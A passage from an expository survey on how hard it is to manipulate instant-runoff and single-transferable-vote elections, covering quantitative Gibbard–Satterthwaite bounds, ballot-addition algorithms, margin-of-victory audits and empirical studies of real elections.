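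For STV, Walsh tested only coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot, and their manipulations were also easy to find. The 2009 paper leaves open whether manipulation is hard in practice when members may need to cast different ballots. Coleman and Teague's exact method for coalitions, which Walsh cites, takes time that grows with the number of complete rankings. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) offers indirect evidence that the problem may be easier than that running time suggests. It proves that, with independent and identically distributed votes, a coalition's chance of success under STV and many other rules rises smoothly with its size, a pattern more typical of easy problems than hard ones.

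### What random ballots can achieve

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that some set of ballots is open to manipulation. Later theorems put a lower limit on how common such sets are. They assume that voters' rankings are independent and that all rankings are equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture. They also measure how far a rule is from one that is immune to manipulation, such as a dictatorship. This distance, ε, is the smallest share of all possible sets of ballots on which the winner would have to change to make the rule immune.

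Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan proved the first of these theorems in 2008, for three candidates. The full version is *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011). If all ballots are random and a randomly chosen voter's ranking is replaced with another random one, the chance that the voter prefers the new winner is at least a constant times ε²/n, provided the rule is neutral, meaning that it treats all candidates alike. For rules that aren't neutral, ε⁶ replaces ε² and the constant is extremely small. The theorem shows that profitable misreports exist, but it has no bearing on computing time, since a voter with three candidates can try all six rankings.

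*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extends the theorem to neutral rules with four or more candidates and makes the random change much smaller. The voter shuffles four neighbouring candidates in their true ranking and leaves the rest in place. This succeeds with probability at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴m³⁴). *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removes the neutrality condition, which ordinary tie-breaking often violates, as the alphabetical rule in the four-candidate election did. Its lower bound on the probability of success is ε¹⁵/(10⁴¹n⁶⁸m¹⁶⁷).

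Both limits are inverse polynomials, so as voters and candidates increase, the chance of success falls no faster than a fixed power of their numbers. In practice, the limits guarantee almost no chance of success. For ten voters and four candidates, even with ε at its maximum of 1, the limit from Isaksson and colleagues is about one in 3 × 10³³, and the one from Mossel and Rácz is below one in 10²⁰⁹. Mossel and Rácz note that their limits are not tight and that they did not try to improve them. Friedgut and colleagues summarise a better result by Xia and Conitzer for STV itself. With a fixed number of candidates, a random misreport's chance of success falls no faster than 1/n.

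A small change to an honest ballot can be enough to produce a profitable misreport. With twenty candidates, a ballot has 17 blocks of four adjacent candidates, and each block can be ordered in 24 ways, so there are at most 408 ballots to test. An agent could run the count on each and keep the best, without knowing anything about how the rule works. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

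But the theorems average over elections as well as over ballots. In most large elections, most voters can't change the result with their ballots, so more sampling wouldn't help them. Under plurality voting with n voters, any one voter can manipulate at most a share of random elections proportional to 1/√n. Friedgut and colleagues add that perhaps only a few voters in an election can find a manipulation efficiently. An agent that votes in thousands of elections could expect to succeed in some of them, at whatever the true rate is, but the theorems don't guarantee success for a particular voter in a particular election. If sampling finds no profitable misreport, one may still exist. For IRV with twenty candidates, exact search can settle this in a fraction of a second, so sampling is more useful against rules with no known fast exact method.

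The assumption of uniformly random preferences is also a weak point. It makes candidates about equally popular, so one ballot is decisive more often than in a typical public election. No theorem of this kind could hold for every pattern of voting, because some patterns produce only elections that nobody can manipulate. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, call the assumption unrealistic but note that more structured preferences, such as single-peaked ones, often make manipulation easier to compute.

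### Rules designed to be harder

If profitable misreports are too easy to find under existing rules, designers can try to make them harder to find. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed adding one round before the normal count. This round pairs off the candidates, and the one whom more voters rank higher in each pair advances. The original rule then picks a winner from the remaining candidates. Adding this round makes manipulation NP-hard even for plurality and Borda.

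The proof uses pairs of tied candidates, so the manipulator's ballot decides each pairing. Each pairing represents a true-or-false statement, and the manipulator's favourite wins only if the choices satisfy a long list of conditions. Under plurality, each condition has its own candidate, who starts two votes behind the favourite. If the manipulator's choices violate the condition, that candidate gains four votes and overtakes the favourite. Finding choices that satisfy every condition is a standard NP-complete problem.

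The result above applies when officials announce the pairings before the vote. If they draw the pairings at random afterwards, manipulation becomes #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. If they alternate between drawing pairings and collecting parts of the ballots, a manipulator needs a plan for every way the draw might go, and manipulation becomes PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

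Elkind and Lipmaa, in *Hybrid Voting Protocols and Hardness of Manipulation*, generalise the idea by combining two or more existing rules, for example using one to narrow the field and another to choose the winner. They show that many such hybrids are NP-hard to manipulate, including some built from rules that are easy to manipulate on their own.

These designs have the same weaknesses as IRV's own hardness. Conitzer and Sandholm's proof requires the number of candidates to grow without limit, and exact ties in so many pairings would be extremely unusual in a large election. With ten candidates and announced pairings, there are only 32 possible sets of survivors. Drawing the pairings at random after the vote adds uncertainty, but ten candidates allow only 945 draws. Twenty allow more than 650 million, so an exact calculation is slow, but here too a manipulator could use an estimate instead.

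Mossel and Rácz's theorem covers every rule that doesn't use chance, including hybrids of such rules and pre-rounds with announced pairings. No such rule can make opportunities for manipulation exponentially rare when votes are uniformly random, unless it is close to a dictatorship or another rule immune to manipulation. But the theorem guarantees so few opportunities that a rule could still be hard to manipulate 99% of the time.

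A theorem that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006 comes closer to ruling that out. Their search method tries any ballot for the manipulator and notes who wins. Then, for each other candidate, it tries a ballot with that candidate first and the original winner last. If exactly two candidates could win, depending on the manipulator's ballot, and the rule is weakly monotone in that election, the method finds both. Weakly monotone means that if some ballot elects a candidate, ranking that candidate first and a rival last will at least stop the rival from winning. If 99% of elections meet both conditions, the method succeeds in at least 99%. The theorem doesn't assume uniform voting, and simulations suggest that when manipulators can change the result at all, they can usually elect only two candidates.

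IRV can fail both conditions. In the four-candidate election, the manipulator could elect A, B or C, yet a ballot ranking A first and C last still elected C. A designer could write a voting rule that makes such failures common, but under that rule, honest support for a candidate would often hurt that candidate.

Conitzer and colleagues mention other ways around the theorem, including a moderate amount of randomness and voting rules that make counting slow. Officials need to count only once, but a manipulator has to repeat the count for every ballot they test. If a count took an hour, testing 408 ballots would take 17 days on one computer but only an hour on 408 computers.

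## Computing the fewest ballots to add

A campaign that can add ballots has to choose how many to add and how to rank the candidates on each, while a single voter has only one ballot to fill in. The one-voter search is fast because a single vote matters only when the lowest candidates are almost tied. A few hundred extra ballots can change who drops out in round after round, so a campaign can't limit its search to near-ties.

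Deshpande and colleagues instead pick an order in which the candidates could drop out, find the smallest number of added ballots that would produce it, and repeat this for every order that ends with the desired winner. The answer is the lowest of these numbers.

### The cheapest ballots for one order

With the last three candidates in San Francisco's District 7, Engardio wins in two of the six possible elimination orders. Eliminating Nguyen first requires adding the 2,192 Engardio ballots, and eliminating Melgar first requires adding the 798 Nguyen ballots. The fewest added ballots that make Engardio win is therefore 798.

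With more candidates, an added ballot can help a campaign in two rounds. Suppose 100 people vote, and B's campaign wants C to drop out first, then D, then A. When C drops out, ten of C's ballots go to B and nine to A. When D follows, eight of D's original 17 ballots go to B and nine to A.

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 34 | 30 | 19 | 17 |
| Add three ballots with D first | 34 | 30 | 19 | 20 |
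| C drops out | 43 | 40 | – | 20 |
| D drops out | 52 | 48 | – | – |
| Write B second on the three added D ballots | 52 | 51 | – | – |
| Add two ballots with B first | 52 | 53 | – | – |

This takes five ballots. Without reusing the three D ballots it would take eight.

The algorithm works through the rounds in the same way. In each round, it adds votes for any remaining candidate who doesn't have more votes than the one who should drop out. It first reuses ballots it added earlier whose candidates have all dropped out, by writing another name on them, and creates new ballots only when those run out.

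Adding ballots to keep a candidate in during a late round can't change who is eliminated earlier. The two B ballots count for B from the start, but the plan already has B surviving every round before the late one, so the extra votes don't affect those eliminations. Deshpande and colleagues prove that no smaller set of ballots can produce the chosen elimination order.

For one order, the work grows in proportion to the number of candidates times the number of distinct rankings on the ballots, which is polynomial. In elections with several winners, adding ballots also raises the number of votes needed to win a seat, so the algorithm repeats the calculation for different totals.

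The difficulty comes from the number of possible elimination orders. With *n* candidates, each candidate wins in (*n* − 1)! of them, which is 24 orders for five candidates, 362,880 for ten, about 479 million for thirteen and about 122 quadrillion for twenty.

### Deleting candidates who cannot matter

In most of those orders, minor candidates outlast major ones, which a modest number of added ballots could not bring about. Deshpande and colleagues avoid searching these orders by deleting candidates first. They set a limit on the number of added ballots and test a group of trailing candidates. For each member, they assume that the rest of the group has dropped out and its ballots have transferred, and that all the added ballots go to that member. If every member would still have fewer votes than every candidate outside the group, the whole group must drop out before anyone else. The algorithm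 then deletes the group and transfers its ballots to their next choices.

The order in which the group's members drop out doesn't affect later tallies, because the tallies in any round of an IRV count depend only on which candidates have already dropped out. *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with multi-winner STV, where the order can change how much a transferred ballot is worth.

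Suppose first choices are A 40, B 35, C 20, D 3 and E 2, and that D's and E's supporters rank only those two candidates. With an allowance of five added ballots, D or E could reach at most ten votes, their combined five plus the five added. C has 20, so the algorithm can drop both D and E, which cuts the possible elimination orders from 120 to six. It then tests the remaining three candidates. C could reach at most 25 votes, fewer than B's 35, so the algorithm can drop C too, leaving two orders.

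With an allowance of 15, D or E could reach 20 and tie with C, so the test fails. C could also tie with B, and B could overtake A. The algorithm therefore can't delete any candidate, and all 120 orders remain.

The test also runs in polynomial time, although that time grows with the fourth power of the number of candidates. Unlike a rule of thumb, it never discards a candidate who could matter. In earlier work on uncounted ballots, Alborz Jelvani and Amélie Marian dropped candidates with under 5% of the vote. Deshpande and colleagues object that this could have unseen effects, since even the survival of a candidate with few votes can decide which rival drops out next.

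Deshpande and colleagues tried the method on a September 2023 poll by FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, and the polling firm WPA Intelligence. The poll asked 801 people to rank 13 Republican presidential candidates. With an allowance of 5%, or 40 ballots, the algorithm deleted eight of the 13 candidates in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Searching the orders of the other five took about a second per candidate. Deshpande and colleagues put the total at 21 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,186 days without deleting any candidates.

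The 1,186-day figure is an extrapolation. The 21-second search looked only for the fewest added ballots a candidate would need to finish in the top two, because nobody could have overtaken Donald Trump with 5% more ballots. A limit slightly above 5% would have kept Mike Pence in the search. He was the strongest of the eight deleted candidates and could reach at most 4.92% of the vote before any ballots were added, while the weakest of the other five was guaranteed at least 9.92%.

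### The 2026 version

*Simpler Than You Think* adapts the method to real voters and larger fields. A campaign can ask new voters to rank D first, but it can't stop them from ranking others below D. If they put A second, their ballots become votes for A once D drops out. The adapted method assumes that these ballots go wherever they would do the most harm, and adds enough others to win anyway. An agent that fills in the added ballots itself doesn't need this assumption, because it controls every ranking on them. The method can also limit the length of the added ballots, for example to the five rankings that New York City allows.

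If the first few eliminations in an order already require adding more ballots than the allowance, the search also skips every other order that begins the same way. Together with splitting the work across processors, this raised the practical limit from eight remaining candidates to ten.

| Search | Candidates left after deletion | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Republican poll, 5% allowance | 5 | 21 seconds |
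| Portland District 1, 4.17% allowance | 7 | 12 minutes |
| Portland District 1, 4.7% allowance | 8 | 13.6 hours |
| Single-winner election | 9 | 4 hours |
| Single-winner election | 10 | 2 days |

Portland's District 1 elected three council members from 16 candidates in 2024. Computing the fewest ballots to add takes longer for this kind of race than for a single-winner race of the same size, because each round can end in a win or an elimination. In a single-winner race, going from nine candidates to ten multiplies the computing time by about twelve, so a race with eleven would probably take more than three weeks.

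The 2026 study also uses a test that deletes more candidates. Under the original test, a candidate stays if the allowance could carry them past at least one candidate outside their group. The new test still deletes them if they would certainly drop out in the following round and the allowance is too small to save both candidates. This raised the largest workable allowance in 18 of the 33 elections with at least six candidates, by an average of 31%.

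As printed, however, the new test can delete a candidate who matters. Suppose 113 people vote like this:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 50 | A |
| 26 | B, C |
| 20 | C |
| 17 | D, C |

D drops out first, which raises C to 37 votes. B drops out next, and C beats A by 63 to 50. Four new ballots for D would change the winner from C to A. D would have 21 votes, so C would drop out first with 20. D would drop out next, and A would beat B by 50 to 26.

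When up to five ballots can be added, the new test deletes D because D could outlast C but not B. C then starts with 37 votes, and A needs 12 added ballots to win, all of them for B. The search would therefore report that A can't win with five added ballots, when four are enough. The test doesn't check whether C would have been eliminated next anyway.

The strategy hidden in this example changes the elimination order, and the study was designed to count strategies of that kind. The example doesn't show that any published result is wrong, but the risk of error is greatest in the 11 of the study's 110 elections that had more than ten candidates, because the search depended on deletion in those elections.

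### Searching backwards from the winner

Election auditors face a similar problem. They need to know how many wrong or missing ballots it would take to change the winner so they can decide how thorough a check must be. The gap in the last round can overstate that number. In the 2011 race for the New South Wales seat of Balmain, the Greens beat the Liberals by 2,477 votes, but they had finished only 775 ahead of Labor in an earlier round. If Labor had overtaken them in that round, the Greens would have been eliminated.

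In *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*, Magrino, Rivest and Shen (2011) build elimination orders backwards from the end of the count, starting with the winner and then the runner-up. As Blom and colleagues explain in their paper on exact IRV margins, the score for each partial ending is the fewest ballot changes that would produce it if only the candidates in it had stood. A linear program, a standard technique for minimising a total under linear constraints, finds this number. Any complete order with the same ending needs at least as many changes, so if the search has already found a way to change the winner with fewer changes, it can discard all those orders at once.

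Blom and colleagues added a quicker test that makes many of the linear programs unnecessary. They illustrate it with an election in which A has 40 first choices, B 21, C 20 and D 5. D drops out first, and its ballots go to B, who then has 26. C drops out next, and all of its ballots go to A, who beats B by 60 to 26.

The final gap is 34, but six new ballots for C would be enough to change the winner. They would tie C with B at 26, and if the tie were broken in C's favor, as the algorithm assumes, all of B's ballots would pass to C, who would beat A by 52 to 40. The search can then ignore every order in which B wins, because B would need more than six new ballots. Only 26 ballots rank B above A, and A starts with 40 first choices, so B would need at least 14 to outlast A. When the search is for changed rather than added ballots, the quicker test reduces the number of linear programs in this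 example from 20 to five.

Blom and colleagues also ran an additions-only version, designed to show whether lost ballots could have changed a result. These were the largest fields among the 28 American elections for which they list results:

| Election | Candidates | Fewest added ballots | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 11 | 2,025 | 0.02 seconds |
| Aspen City Council, 2009 | 11 | 70 | 0.9 seconds |
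| Oakland mayor, 2014 | 17 | 20,402 | 4.8 seconds |
| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 18 | 101,674 | 1.3 seconds |
| Minneapolis mayor, 2013 | 36 | 13,898 | 1.2 seconds |

The 2011 method took 45 and 50 seconds on the first two and found no answer for the other three within 12 hours. In 26 of the 28 elections, the fewest ballots that had to be added equalled the runner-up's deficit in the last round.

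The algorithm solved both the Minneapolis race, which had 36 candidates, and the San Francisco race in under two seconds, without removing any candidates beforehand. The fewest ballots to add came to 17.5% of the ballots cast in Minneapolis and 68% in San Francisco. These results suggest that margin algorithms are feasible for larger single-winner elections, although *Simpler Than You Think* describes them as feasible only for smaller contests.

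However, it finds only the fewest ballots needed to elect anyone other than the actual winner, whereas Deshpande and colleagues find a victory gap for each losing candidate. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017) notes that the backward search is easy to extend to a chosen set of alternative winners. Combining that extension with the additions-only version should give the victory gap for any one candidate. It would probably take longer for candidates far behind, because the search can discard fewer elimination orders when more ballots are needed.

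Margins remain harder to compute for multi-winner elections. Their tallies can depend on the order of earlier rounds, so the search has to run forwards from the first round. A 2019 algorithm could find exact margins only for two-seat elections, and otherwise gave only a lower bound. The 2025 paper by Blom, Ek and colleagues raises those bounds in many cases and finds exact margins more often in small elections.

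### Where the search stays hard

Deletion stops working when the allowance is large compared with the gaps between candidates. In New York City's 15-candidate primary for Council District 26 in 2021, the largest workable allowance was 8.5%, and no losing candidate could have won with that few added ballots. The 2026 study estimated the smallest victory gap by keeping only the top ten candidates and got 9.02%, which it treats as an upper limit.

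The computation is harder when the candidates are nearly equal. If every candidate is within the allowance of the others in every round, the algorithm can't delete anyone. With twenty such candidates, it would have to consider about 122 million billion elimination orders for each possible winner. The backward search would also slow down, because its quick test relies on some candidates being far ahead of others.

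This could easily happen in a small vote among software agents. If twelve agents vote on fifteen plans, one extra ballot adds 8% to the total, and each plan will probably get only a few first-choice votes, if any. The one-voter search can still find the best single ballot to add, but deletion may not help at all when several ballots are added.

None of these methods changes the worst case. Deshpande and colleagues say their reductions can't, given Bartholdi and Orlin's proof, and Blom and colleagues describe their own algorithm as exponential in the worst case. Puzzle elections like the one behind Bartholdi and Orlin's proof are full of deliberate near-ties, which make deletion fail.

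However, a manipulator only needs a set of ballots small enough for it to add, not the smallest possible set. Deshpande and colleagues show that adding ballots that rank only one candidate never hurts that candidate. A manipulator can therefore use binary search to find how many of these ballots it needs, recounting after each guess and halving the remaining range. In District 7, this finds Engardio's 2,192 in at most 16 recounts. Having more candidates would make each recount slower but wouldn't require more recounts. Computational hardness can at most keep a manipulator from finding a smaller set, such as the 798 ballots for Nguyen, so the protection it offers depends on how often a smaller set exists and how many ballots it saves.

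## Simple and complex strategies in real elections

*Simpler Than You Think* compares simple and complex ways of adding ballots in 110 real elections by computing victory gaps. A losing candidate's victory gap is the smallest number of added ballots needed for that candidate to win, expressed as a percentage of the ballots cast.

A candidate's strategy is selfish if at least one of the smallest sufficient sets of added ballots names only that candidate, and non-selfish if every such set includes a ballot that names someone else. Ties therefore count as selfish, which makes sense here because nobody needs to search for a complex strategy that takes just as many ballots.

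| Elections | Number | Candidates | Allowance | Elections with a non-selfish strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Democratic primaries, 2021, smaller fields | 47 | 2–10 | 40% | 11 |
| New York Democratic primaries, 2021, larger fields | 7 | 11–15 | 8.5–35% | 0 |
| Alaska, 2024 | 52 | 2–8 | 100% | 0 |
| Portland City Council, 2024, three seats per district | 4 | 16–30 | 4.7–12.36% | 0 |

With up to 20% added ballots, every strategy the study found in the 106 single-winner contests was selfish. In six of the New York primaries with many candidates, the search had to stop below 20%. Over the full range tested, 43 of the 54 New York primaries and all 52 Alaska contests had only selfish strategies.

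### The New York exceptions

In the 11 exceptions, 15 losing candidates had a non-selfish strategy, and each needed at least 20.3% more ballots to win. None of the 15 was the losing candidate closest to victory. In all 11 races, the strategy that required the fewest additional ballots for that candidate was selfish.

The largest reported reduction in added ballots is in Council District 23, where the fourth-placed candidate could have won with 27.0% more ballots, all for that candidate, or with 20.3% more, including 2.2% for the runner-up. In an election with 16,532 ballots, the second plan needs about 1,100 fewer added ballots. The ballots for the runner-up eliminate the actual winner before the final round. Many of the winner's ballots then pass to the fourth-placed candidate, who faces a weaker opponent in that round. In District 18, the same kind of plan reduces the added ballots needed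 only from 27.9% to 27.4%, or by roughly 70 ballots.

Even these strategies consist mostly of self-support. The strategy in District 48 uses the most help for a rival, and about a fifth of its added ballots go to that rival. For eight of the 15 candidates, the helping ballots rank a rival first and the candidate second, so they transfer to the candidate if the rival is eliminated. One candidate in District 5 needed about 8,100 added ballots, of which only 31 were of this kind. The study gives the number of ballots needed under pure self-support only for the candidates in Districts 18 and 23, so it is unclear how many ballots the other 13 would have saved by helping a rival.

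In Portland, every strategy found on the actual ballots was selfish, but non-selfish strategies appeared when the study resampled the ballots. It drew ballots at random from the real ones, with replacement, to build slightly different versions of the same election. In District 1, Timur Ender could win a seat within a 4% allowance in about a fifth of the resampled elections, and the smallest additions were non-selfish in 61% of those. Noah Ernst could win in nearly all of the resampled elections, and the smallest additions were non-selfish in 12% of those.

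A strategy can be labelled non-selfish even when nearly all the added ballots go to the candidate it is meant to help. In District 2, the fourth-placed candidate had a non-selfish strategy for displacing one of the winners in 85 of 100 resampled elections, but on average only 0.02% of the added ballots (about one in 4,300) went to anyone else. Because Portland elects three members per district and passes a winner's surplus votes to other candidates, these results are weaker evidence about IRV than the single-winner contests are.

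### When helping a rival pays

Deshpande and colleagues showed in 2024 which kinds of added ballot can be optimal. With one seat to fill, a strategist need only consider ballots that list losing candidates, with the intended winner either last or absent. A ballot reaches the intended winner only after everyone ranked above the winner has been eliminated, so those candidates are all losers. It then stays with the winner until the count ends, so any names below the winner make no difference.

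This result limits the form of the ballots, and a ballot naming only the intended winner fits that form. The result can therefore hold in an election where every optimal strategy is selfish, and it does not show how often helping a rival is more efficient.

There is one exception: when an election fills several seats, it can help to rank a winner in the middle of a ballot. Suppose a candidate has few first choices but many second and third choices. A few added ballots might keep that candidate in the count through the early rounds, after which transfers alone are enough to win a seat. The added ballots can then pass, at reduced value, to the next candidate listed.

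Under IRV, helping a rival can reduce the number of ballots a runner-up needs to win only if it eliminates the original winner before the final round. If the same two candidates reach the final round, the runner-up still has to make up the same deficit, and only ballots that have reached the runner-up by then help close it.

San Francisco's District 7 meets this condition. Melgar led Nguyen by 797 votes when three candidates were left, then beat Engardio by 2,191. Helping Nguyen would have required votes equal to about 2.2% of the ballots then in the count, compared with about 6.0% for self-support. As shares of all 39,322 ballots cast, these are 2.0% and 5.6%.

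In New York's Council District 1, by contrast, Christopher Marte had 9,801 votes when three candidates remained, Jenny Low had 5,056 and Gigi Li had 4,662. Eliminating Marte at that point would have taken 9,886 added ballots to lift both rivals above him. Low needed only 3,732 added ballots to beat him in the last round.

Other elections suggest that District 7 is unusual. Graham-Squire and McCune print final-three tables for five races chosen for paradoxes or other flaws: District 7, Alaska's August 2022 special election, and contests in Burlington, Pierce County and Minneapolis. Calculations from those tables show that a selfish strategy needs the fewest added ballots for every losing candidate except Engardio, or nine of the ten. Blom and colleagues' margin calculations also suggest this, since the fewest added ballots nearly always equalled the runner-up's last-round deficit.

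The 2023 Republican poll shows how much the answer depends on the goal. Deshpande and colleagues calculated what each of Donald Trump's main rivals would need to win, and what they would need to finish in the top two:

| Candidate | Cheapest way to win | Cheapest way into the top two | Selfish way into the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSantis | 12.87% for DeSantis | 2% for Christie, 0.87% for DeSantis | 6.63% |
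| Ramaswamy | 17.75% for Ramaswamy | 1.25% for Christie | 4.25% |
| Haley | 24.8% for Haley | Already second | – |
| Christie | 36.35% for Christie | 3.75% for Christie, 0.87% for DeSantis | Not given |

To win, every rival needed the fewest added ballots with a selfish strategy, which adds ballots only for that rival. Reaching the top two, however, required finishing ahead of Haley, who was only fifth in first choices and relied on transfers. Many of Christie's supporters ranked Haley second, while Haley's supporters were less likely to rank Christie second. Haley would not receive the transfers from Christie's supporters if she was eliminated before him. Ramaswamy could therefore take second place with ten added ballots for Christie in a poll of 801 people, instead of 34 for himself.

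Haley could be eliminated early and Trump could not, which explains the difference between the two goals. The poll is good evidence that controlling the elimination order can greatly reduce the number of ballots needed. But second place doesn't count in a single-winner election, so the poll does not contradict the finding that selfish strategies usually require the fewest ballots to win.

### Which elections, and how far the search went

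The result for 20% added ballots comes from 59 of the 106 single-winner elections. In the other 47, the search found no losing candidate who could win with up to 20% more ballots, so there was no strategy to classify.

Complex strategies also had little chance to appear in many of the Alaska contests. Ten had only two candidates, so there was no third candidate to help. The losers in those races would have needed between 87.6% and 94.5% more ballots to win, because they had only about 3% to 6% of the vote. Another 26 contests had three candidates, and the weakest in each would have needed at least 57.8% more ballots to win. That leaves 16 contests with four or more candidates.

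The study could search less of the range in New York's seven largest fields. In three of them, no losing candidate could win within the allowance. In the other four, the search found strategies for only seven losing candidates in total. Candidate removal is also riskiest in these races, because it is most likely to delete someone who matters. The evidence is therefore weakest for large fields, which offer the most possible elimination orders for steering.

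The study's elections are not a random sample, because they were chosen for their size and variety. Graham-Squire and McCune found eight races with flaws other than exhausted ballots. Five were local elections in San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley or Minneapolis, and the study includes no local elections from those cities. Another of the eight, Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House, seems to be in the sample under the wrong year. The Alaska table has a row for the 2024 US House race, with 330,298 votes, and another labelled "House of Rep." with 189,389. The second row closely matches the special election in its vote total and in its two losers, each 2.7% short.

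*Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods*, from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, covers a much larger collection of about 4,000 ranked elections, some 2,000 of them political contests in the United States, Australia and Scotland. It finds IRV mostly resistant to undesirable strategic voting. That result compares voting methods and doesn't establish how often a non-selfish strategy requires the fewest added ballots, but the same ballots could be used to measure this.

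For a public election, 20% is a large allowance for extra voters. In New York's 2021 mayoral primary it would have meant almost 189,000 more people, so the exceptions above 20% have little practical importance there. But in a vote among twelve software agents, three extra ballots are enough to exceed 20%.

### What robustness to added ballots means

The abstract of *Simpler Than You Think* describes ranked-choice voting as "robust to ballot-addition manipulation", but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that elaborate strategies rarely need fewer added ballots than simple ones. Campaigns would therefore rarely have to study elimination orders or recruit voters for their rivals. Adding ballots can still change the winner. In New York City's mayoral primary, Kathryn Garcia lost to Eric Adams by 7,197 votes in the final round, so 7,198 more ballots for Garcia would have changed the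 result. In Alaska's House District 28, about eight more ballots would have been enough.

A manipulator hardly needs a computer to find strategies like these. A runner-up's selfish strategy is to make up the last-round deficit, which election officials publish. For candidates further back, a manipulator can find the number of votes needed with a few recounts.

Suppose a candidate can win with *s* added selfish ballots, or with a smaller number, *c*, of the best possible ballots. Hardness can stop only a manipulator who can add at least *c* ballots but fewer than *s*, because no strategy works with fewer than *c*, and selfish ballots are enough with *s* or more. For Engardio, that range is at least 798 ballots but fewer than 2,192. For the fourth-placed candidate in New York's District 23, it is between about 3,360 and 4,460.

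When the strategy that needs the fewest added ballots is selfish, *s* equals *c* and that range is empty. This was true of every losing candidate who the study found could win with up to 20% added ballots. The study's main finding counts against hardness as a safeguard, because the difficulty of finding complex additions doesn't matter if simple ones work as well.

Even where the range isn't empty, computational hardness may offer no protection. With three candidates left in District 7, a manipulator would have had only six elimination orders to check. The obstacle is getting the extra ballots counted.

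### Added ballots and misreports

The study measures added ballots, and its results do not carry over to voters who misrank candidates on their own ballots. A supporter who honestly ranks a candidate first is already casting the ballot that the selfish strategy calls for. The finding that selfish strategies need the fewest added ballots therefore does not show whether misranking candidates helps a voter.

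Some voters in Alaska's August 2022 special election could have gotten a result they preferred by misreporting their rankings, even though the smallest winning addition of ballots for each losing candidate was selfish. Nick Begich could have won with about 5,200 new ballots ranking him first. He could also have won if about 2,600 of the voters who ranked Sarah Palin first and him second had swapped the two. Palin would then have been eliminated first, and Begich would have beaten Mary Peltola, whom those voters ranked last.

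In Alaska's ten two-candidate contests, by contrast, the smallest additions were also selfish, but no voter could have gained by misreporting. With two candidates, a voter's only alternatives to an honest ranking are to put the worse candidate first or to rank nobody.

*Simpler Than You Think* argues in a footnote that the number of added ballots is an upper limit on the number of existing ballots someone would have to alter. This limit held in District 7, but the ballots to alter belonged to Melgar's supporters, who had no reason to help Engardio. Because the limit allows changes to anyone's ballot, it doesn't show how many voters would have to misreport in their own interest, or whether any could gain by doing so.

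Misreports can also fail because too many voters take part, which cannot happen with selfish additions. In the 2008 race for Pierce County executive in Washington State, the Republican Shawn Bunney led on first choices but lost to Pat McCarthy in the final round. Calvin Goings, who finished third, could have won with about 14,800 new first-choice ballots, and any larger number would also have worked. About the same number of Bunney's supporters could have elected Goings by ranking him first. But if more than 26,482 had done so, Bunney would have been eliminated before McCarthy, and McCarthy would still have won.

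A candidate's power to change existing ballots is also limited. Deshpande and colleagues consider a candidate who can persuade supporters to reorder only the names below the candidate's own, as campaigns do when they endorse a second choice. This does not help the candidate, because those rankings count only after the candidate has been eliminated or has won. The misreport that benefits Engardio is more drastic because it requires his supporters to rank Nguyen above him.

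Several other studies provide direct evidence on misreports by measuring how often a group of voters could gain by misreporting together. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) summarises earlier work in which groups could consistently gain less often under IRV than under other classical rules, in both simulated and experimental data. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026), the share of elections in a Netflix dataset that a group could manipulate under IRV stayed below 12%, whatever the number of candidates. According to *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026), IRV with three candidates is one of the few rules that keep this share below 100% when a very large number of voters rank candidates at random.

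The results are less clear for individual voters. In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki used 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents to estimate how much each respondent would gain by voting strategically. When voters could predict the result fairly precisely and few others were strategic, the average gain was about five times larger under plurality voting than under IRV. But when predictions were precise and everyone else voted honestly, a larger share of voters could gain something under IRV than under plurality. These opportunities tended to disappear as predictions became less precise.

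## What a manipulator has to know about the other ballots

To gain by misreporting their preferences, a voter has to find out how everyone else is voting and then work out which ballot exploits it. Under IRV, a voter who knows all the other ballots can compute the best reply in a fraction of a second, even with twenty candidates. But ballots are usually secret until the count, and a faster computer can't make up for information missing from the polls.

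### Neural networks with partial information

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how much a single voter can gain without knowing the other ballots. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks, of 26 sizes, to vote in committee-sized elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities, which are numbers for how much the voter values each candidate, and one kind of information about the electorate's honest preferences:

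| Information | Content |
|---|---|
| Plurality scores | How many first choices each candidate has |
| Plurality ranking | The order of the candidates by first choices |
| Majority matrix | Who wins each head-to-head comparison |
| Margin matrix | Who wins each comparison, and by how much |
| Qualitative margin matrix | Who wins each comparison, with the wins ordered by size |
| Honest winner | Who wins if everyone votes honestly |

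A network gave every possible ranking a probability, and the researchers submitted the most likely one as the voter's ballot. In training, they marked a ranking as correct if it would have given the voter the best result. All the other voters voted honestly.

The study covered plurality, IRV, the Borda count and five rules that always elect a Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate who beats every rival head to head, if there is one. The five are Black, Nanson, Stable Voting, Minimax and Split Cycle. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Split Cycle discards the narrowest win in each cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and elects whoever then has no defeats.

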